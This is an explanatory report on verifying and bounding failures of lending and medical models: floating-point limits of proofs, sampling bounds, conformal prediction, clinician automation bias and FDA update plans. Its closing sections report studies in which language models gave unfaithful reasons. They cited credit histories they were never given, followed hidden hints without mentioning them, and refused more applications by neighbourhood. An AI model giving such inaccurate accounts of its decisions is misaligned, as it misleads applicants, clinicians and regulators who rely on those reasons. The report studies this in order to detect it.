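Most verifiers treat a model's numbers as exact, but a deployed model usually stores them to about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that divides *x* by |*x*| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output always increases with *x*. In 32-bit arithmetic it can decrease, since an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

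The order of operations can also change a model's output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 because rounding the first sum drops the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can therefore be sound for the model in exact arithmetic but not for the deployed model, especially if the hardware changes the order between runs.

Rounding is less of a problem for tree ensembles. It can make two different numbers equal, but it can't reverse their order. If every tree is monotone and the computer always adds the trees' outputs in the same order, the rounded total is also monotone, so a tree-by-tree proof still holds. SoftSign fails because *x* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and rounding affects them differently.

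If a rise in one tree has to offset a fall in another, the proof needs a margin larger than the rounding error. The repaired example model has a margin of 3 points, which is ample. A lender could also store each leaf's points as a whole number of thousandths, so that addition is exact in any order.

Kumar guarded against mismatches by converting the thresholds in his formulas to 32-bit numbers and running every counterexample through the real model. Running the counterexamples catches false alarms, but it can't check the solver's result when the solver finds no counterexample.

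In principle, one could verify the deployed program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code for which they knew the correct verdicts. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. For now, a lender with a neural network is better off proving the property for the model in exact arithmetic and separately testing whether the deployed program behaves differently.

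### Errors outside the proof

The formula may not match the model. For example, XGBoost stores a constant, the base score, separately from its trees, and Kumar warns that leaving it out of the formula shifts every output. A proof of monotonicity would still be correct, because the constant cancels when two outputs are compared, but a proof that the output stays below a limit could be wrong.

The property may also be too weak to matter. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* points out that a constant function satisfies every monotonicity rule. A lender whose model gave every applicant 20 points could prove the model monotone in every input, even though it would approve everyone.

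Processing the model's output can break the proven property, as in the earlier example of calibrating two groups separately. The lender can avoid this by adding the calibration to the formula and verifying the whole calculation.

Retraining produces a new model, which needs a new proof. A proof that covered a range of possible weights would still hold after small updates, but Wurm shows that verifying a network with uncertain weights is in general a harder class of problem, even for networks simple enough to be easy to verify otherwise. Running the check again after each update is more practical.

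Some claims about a model need to be checked again even if the model stays the same. *CERBO* (2026) describes a tool that certifies whether people refused by a tree ensemble could gain approval through specific actions, and what share of them could. That share depends on who applies, so a lender would have to recalculate it when its applicant pool changes. A proof of monotonicity would not need to be redone for that reason, because it depends only on the model and the input domain.

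### Who accepts such proofs

In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the regulator EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. They concluded in their April 2023 report that formal methods can help to meet some of EASA's certification objectives for machine learning, including those on robustness and intended behaviour. They do not recommend particular tools, and they acknowledge that the methods need to scale better.

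*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) argues that formal verification of monotonicity "may become mandatory in future regulations". Its case study is a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The network should not, for instance, predict a shorter distance for a faster landing. The method uses integer programming to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. An engineer can use these bounds even if the network is not perfectly monotone.

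The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Firms can cite it as a recognised procedure, but it is little direct help to a lender that wants to prove that a tree ensemble is monotone.

None of the credit, medical or insurance rules described earlier requires a proof, though several allow for one. The rules do not show whether any regulator in these fields has accepted one.

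A regulator would find a proof harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone with access to the model can run. The organisers of the verification competition faced the same problem when two tools disagreed. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers required the tool that reported a violation to produce a valid counterexample. A firm could make its proof easier to check by giving the regulator the model, the formula and the property to check with a different solver.

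## Bounding violations when proof is out of reach

Proof is out of reach when a model is too large for any verifier to finish checking, or when nobody can formally state the property to be proved. For example, a hospital may want a skin-image model never to call a melanoma harmless, but no simple formula over pixels identifies the images that show a melanoma, so a solver cannot search for violations. Language models that read loan applications or doctors' notes present the same problem.

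A validator can still run such a model on a sample of cases, count the failures, and bound how often it fails on similar cases.

### No violations in *n* checks

Suppose a model breaks a property for a share *p* of applicants. If a validator draws *n* applicants independently, the chance that none of them exposes a violation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the example model, adding one missed payment exposes the fault for 1% of applicants. The probability of missing the fault is therefore 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 with 50 checks and 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 with 300.

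In practice the validator doesn't know *p* and has to reason backwards from a clean result. Any value of *p* that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. If 300 checks find no violations, the upper bound on the share of applicants for whom the property fails is about 1%. The bound never reaches zero, so it can't replace a proof where a rule allows no exceptions.

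The validator must also choose *n* in advance and report every test. A lender that tested the example model on three separate batches of 50 applicants would have about a 94% chance of finding no violations in at least one batch, which it could then show a regulator.

### Rare groups and changed populations

The bound applies to the average failure rate across applicants like those in the sample. Of 300 typical applicants, only about 15 have credit use above 90%, so a test that finds no violations bounds the failure rate in that group at about 18%.

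A validator who suspects a problem in one group should sample that group directly. Here the fault affects members with exactly one missed payment, who make up one in five of the group, so 14 checks within the group have a better than 95% chance of finding it. Sampling from all applicants would take 299 checks to pass 95%.

The bound also stops being valid when the population changes, whereas a proof of monotonicity would still hold. If a recession raises the share of applicants with credit use above 90% from 5% to 25%, and the mix of missed payments stays the same, the fault affects 5% of applicants instead of 1%, even though the model has not changed.

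For images, each check also needs a correct diagnosis to compare with the model's output. Getting that diagnosis may require a biopsy, so a hospital can rarely run thousands of checks for an uncommon disease.

### Training with a safety test

A lender can build this kind of test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms that do so Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, for which zero or less is acceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure δ. An algorithm *a* that learns from data *D* must then satisfy

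Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Their algorithms work in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate model that performs well and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on *g* for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "no solution found".

Suppose the example lender tolerates violations for at most 0.5% of applicants and sets δ at 5%. A candidate then passes only if about 600 checks find no violations. The example model, which fails for 1% of applicants, would pass only about 0.2% of the time. The lender has to keep the training data separate from the data used for these checks because training favours candidates that happen to do well on the data it uses.

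Thomas and colleagues tested the method on insulin dosing in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The algorithm started from an existing rule for how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal and searched for a better one. The constraint was that a new rule must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, with dangerously low levels counting most.

In comparison, an ordinary learning algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often proposed rules that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could safely improve on the original rule with one to five months of data.

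By the 3/*n* rule, 200 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate in the simulator. The theoretical guarantee was only approximate because this version relied on what the researchers call "reasonable but false assumptions" about the statistics. The constraint also applied to average blood sugar outcomes, so a dosing rule could satisfy it and still recommend a dangerous dose. A manufacturer would therefore need a separate limit on doses. The researchers did not intend the algorithm for clinical use.

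*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the approach to language models, using the same data split, candidate selection and safety test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model trained by someone else's algorithm. A lender could still run the safety test on a vendor's model, but would have no replacement if the model failed.

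### What conformal prediction promises a patient

Conformal prediction bounds the probability that the correct answer is missing from a model's output. It replaces the model's single answer with a set that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives a probability to each possible skin diagnosis. The hospital also has the records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses, which it did not use for training. It scores each of these patients as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 60% to a harmless mole, 25% to melanoma and less than 15% to anything else, the list contains the mole and melanoma.

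The method works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, which is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking if the patient comes from the same population as the other 99. The score therefore falls within the first 90 with probability 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) states that the only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will then tend to be long.

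A 90% conformal guarantee is an average over patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The prediction sets could contain the right answer for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients and still meet the guarantee. The paper also reports that, in a real collection of skin images, the sets included the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than required for harmless moles.

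A doctor therefore can't tell a patient that this particular set has a 90% chance of containing their diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies this as a common misreading. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual without producing degenerate sets. A hospital can instead calibrate separately for each group it cares about, if it has enough patients in each.

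*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor coverage for later patients. With 99 calibration patients, the true coverage will be below 85% about 6% of the time. A hospital that needs a stronger guarantee can calibrate on more patients or choose a stricter threshold.

### Tested performance or explanation

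A medical model that performs well in tests may not need to be explained. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never required explanations of how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that post-hoc explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding, and that regulators should focus on whether a system is safe and effective. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued the same year that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and recommended thorough validation instead.

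According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, several authors expect clinicians to show automation bias, treating a black box as an authority and following it even when they have good reasons not to.

The pneumonia model described earlier suggests a stronger objection. A test on similar records would have counted its predictions of low risk for asthmatic patients as accurate, and people found the danger by reading a model. Aspirin is a weaker precedent than it seems, because a drug trial measures what happens when doctors use the drug, while a test on old records measures only how well a model predicts what happened when doctors weren't using it. A randomised trial of the pneumonia model might have revealed the problem, but patients would have been harmed.

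### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The argument for explanations as a safeguard depends on clinicians using them to reject bad advice, as does the FDA's exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can review. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance:

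- five found an improvement
- six found no effect
- two found that explanations made performance worse.

In three studies, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept the error. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

Some of the benefit people attribute to explanations may come from the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

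Wrong predictions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, in 12 of the last 40 cases, but the first ten had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the product.

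*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

Citations to medical sources can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians a language model that cited its sources, and their accuracy on dermatology questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the citations did not support the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought the citations did. The numbers are small, and the errors with convincing citations may also have been harder to spot.

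*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one exception, a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanations may therefore help, but a hospital can't assume they will expose a faulty model. It would have to test its own clinicians with its own explanations, including cases where the model is wrong.

Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this restored some of the accuracy that clinicians lost to bad predictions. However, the clinicians also became more likely to fail to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

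### Keeping evidence valid through updates

The evidence a manufacturer collects applies to one version of a model. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers get advance approval for changes they specify in a predetermined change control plan.

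The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

The validation methods matter most for the statistical guarantee. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance says they should include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 85% of cases among patients whose data were not used in training.

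Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the manufacturer from lowering the standard after a disappointing result, but the chance of passing a substandard update still grows as more updates are tested. If each of ten updates were just below the standard and had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. Reusing the same test patients each year would also weaken the evidence, because developers would gradually learn which changes score well on those patients.

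A manufacturer could include a proof among its criteria, for instance by running a verifier on every new version to confirm that a dose never exceeds a limit. The guidance is not binding and allows this.

### Reasons that language models give

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, whether or not that reason influenced the decision. Researchers usually test for this influence by changing the input and running the model again.

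In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models as mortgage underwriters. They took 8,373 real applications and made two versions of each, with the same finances but different neighbourhoods. Three of the models refused more applications when the neighbourhood had many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth made nearly the same decisions for both versions but gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood one.

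One model, already adapted for finance, often gave credit history as a reason for refusal, and did so more often for minority neighbourhoods. The application contained no credit history, so this reason could not have been true, and a US lender could not lawfully send it in an adverse action notice. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help, and often led them to give the vague reason "other" more frequently for minority neighbourhoods.

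The models had at most 8 billion parameters and received less financial information than a real underwriter would, so larger models might do better. The neighbourhood's minority share was also an explicit input, which a lender could leave out.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on medical questions in three leading commercial models from 2025. Removing the information behind one reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. When the question included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Two almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third mentioned it in about half of cases.

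In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed, one at a time, the medical concepts that six models had cited, and found that only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Removals changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%).

The hint experiment is the more convincing of these tests, because a model that follows a hint without mentioning it has left out something that demonstrably changed its answer. Removing one fact at a time can make an accurate explanation look false. If two symptoms each point to the same disease, a good doctor would keep the diagnosis if either one were removed. This may also be why correct answers scored lower, since a model's answer is less likely to change when its confidence is high.

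A language model's stated reasons carry some information about its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a language model would answer related questions. Reading its explanations improved their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations are therefore useful to someone investigating a model, but far too many errors remain for a legal notice that has to be accurate every time.

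### What checks on language models can guarantee

A true reason for a decision may still be bad advice if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing both because its assets are too high and because it owns a suitable home. A language model mentioned only the assets. The family could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

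In tests of 20 models on refusals that mostly had several independent causes, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason had this fault. Asking another language model whether the reasons were correct hardly ever exposed it. Exact rules made the decisions, so Arunkumar V could detect the fault with a program that tried every change to the facts the explanation mentioned. The only uncertain step was extracting those facts from the text, which the study did with a language model. Its verdicts agreed with a person's in 95% of a sample of 200.

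A lender can get the same advantage by keeping the language model out of the decision. A tested credit model decides, a method such as SHAP selects the reasons, and the language model only puts them into words. It shouldn't choose the reasons itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models' rankings of the important inputs were generally a poor match for those from SHAP or logistic regression. Ordinary software can then block any notice that names a factor not on the approved list, and this check is exact if the notice uses fixed reason codes.

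If the language model makes the decision, such a filter can still guarantee that the model never cites a credit history it wasn't given, but can't establish that the facts the model cites led to the decision.

The lender can also test pairs of applications, as Agarwal and colleagues did. If changing the neighbourhood alters none of 3,000 decisions, the lender can be 95% confident that it would alter at most about 0.1% of decisions on similar applications. That bound holds only for the same model, settings and prompt, so the lender would have to test again after rewording the prompt or accepting an update from the vendor.
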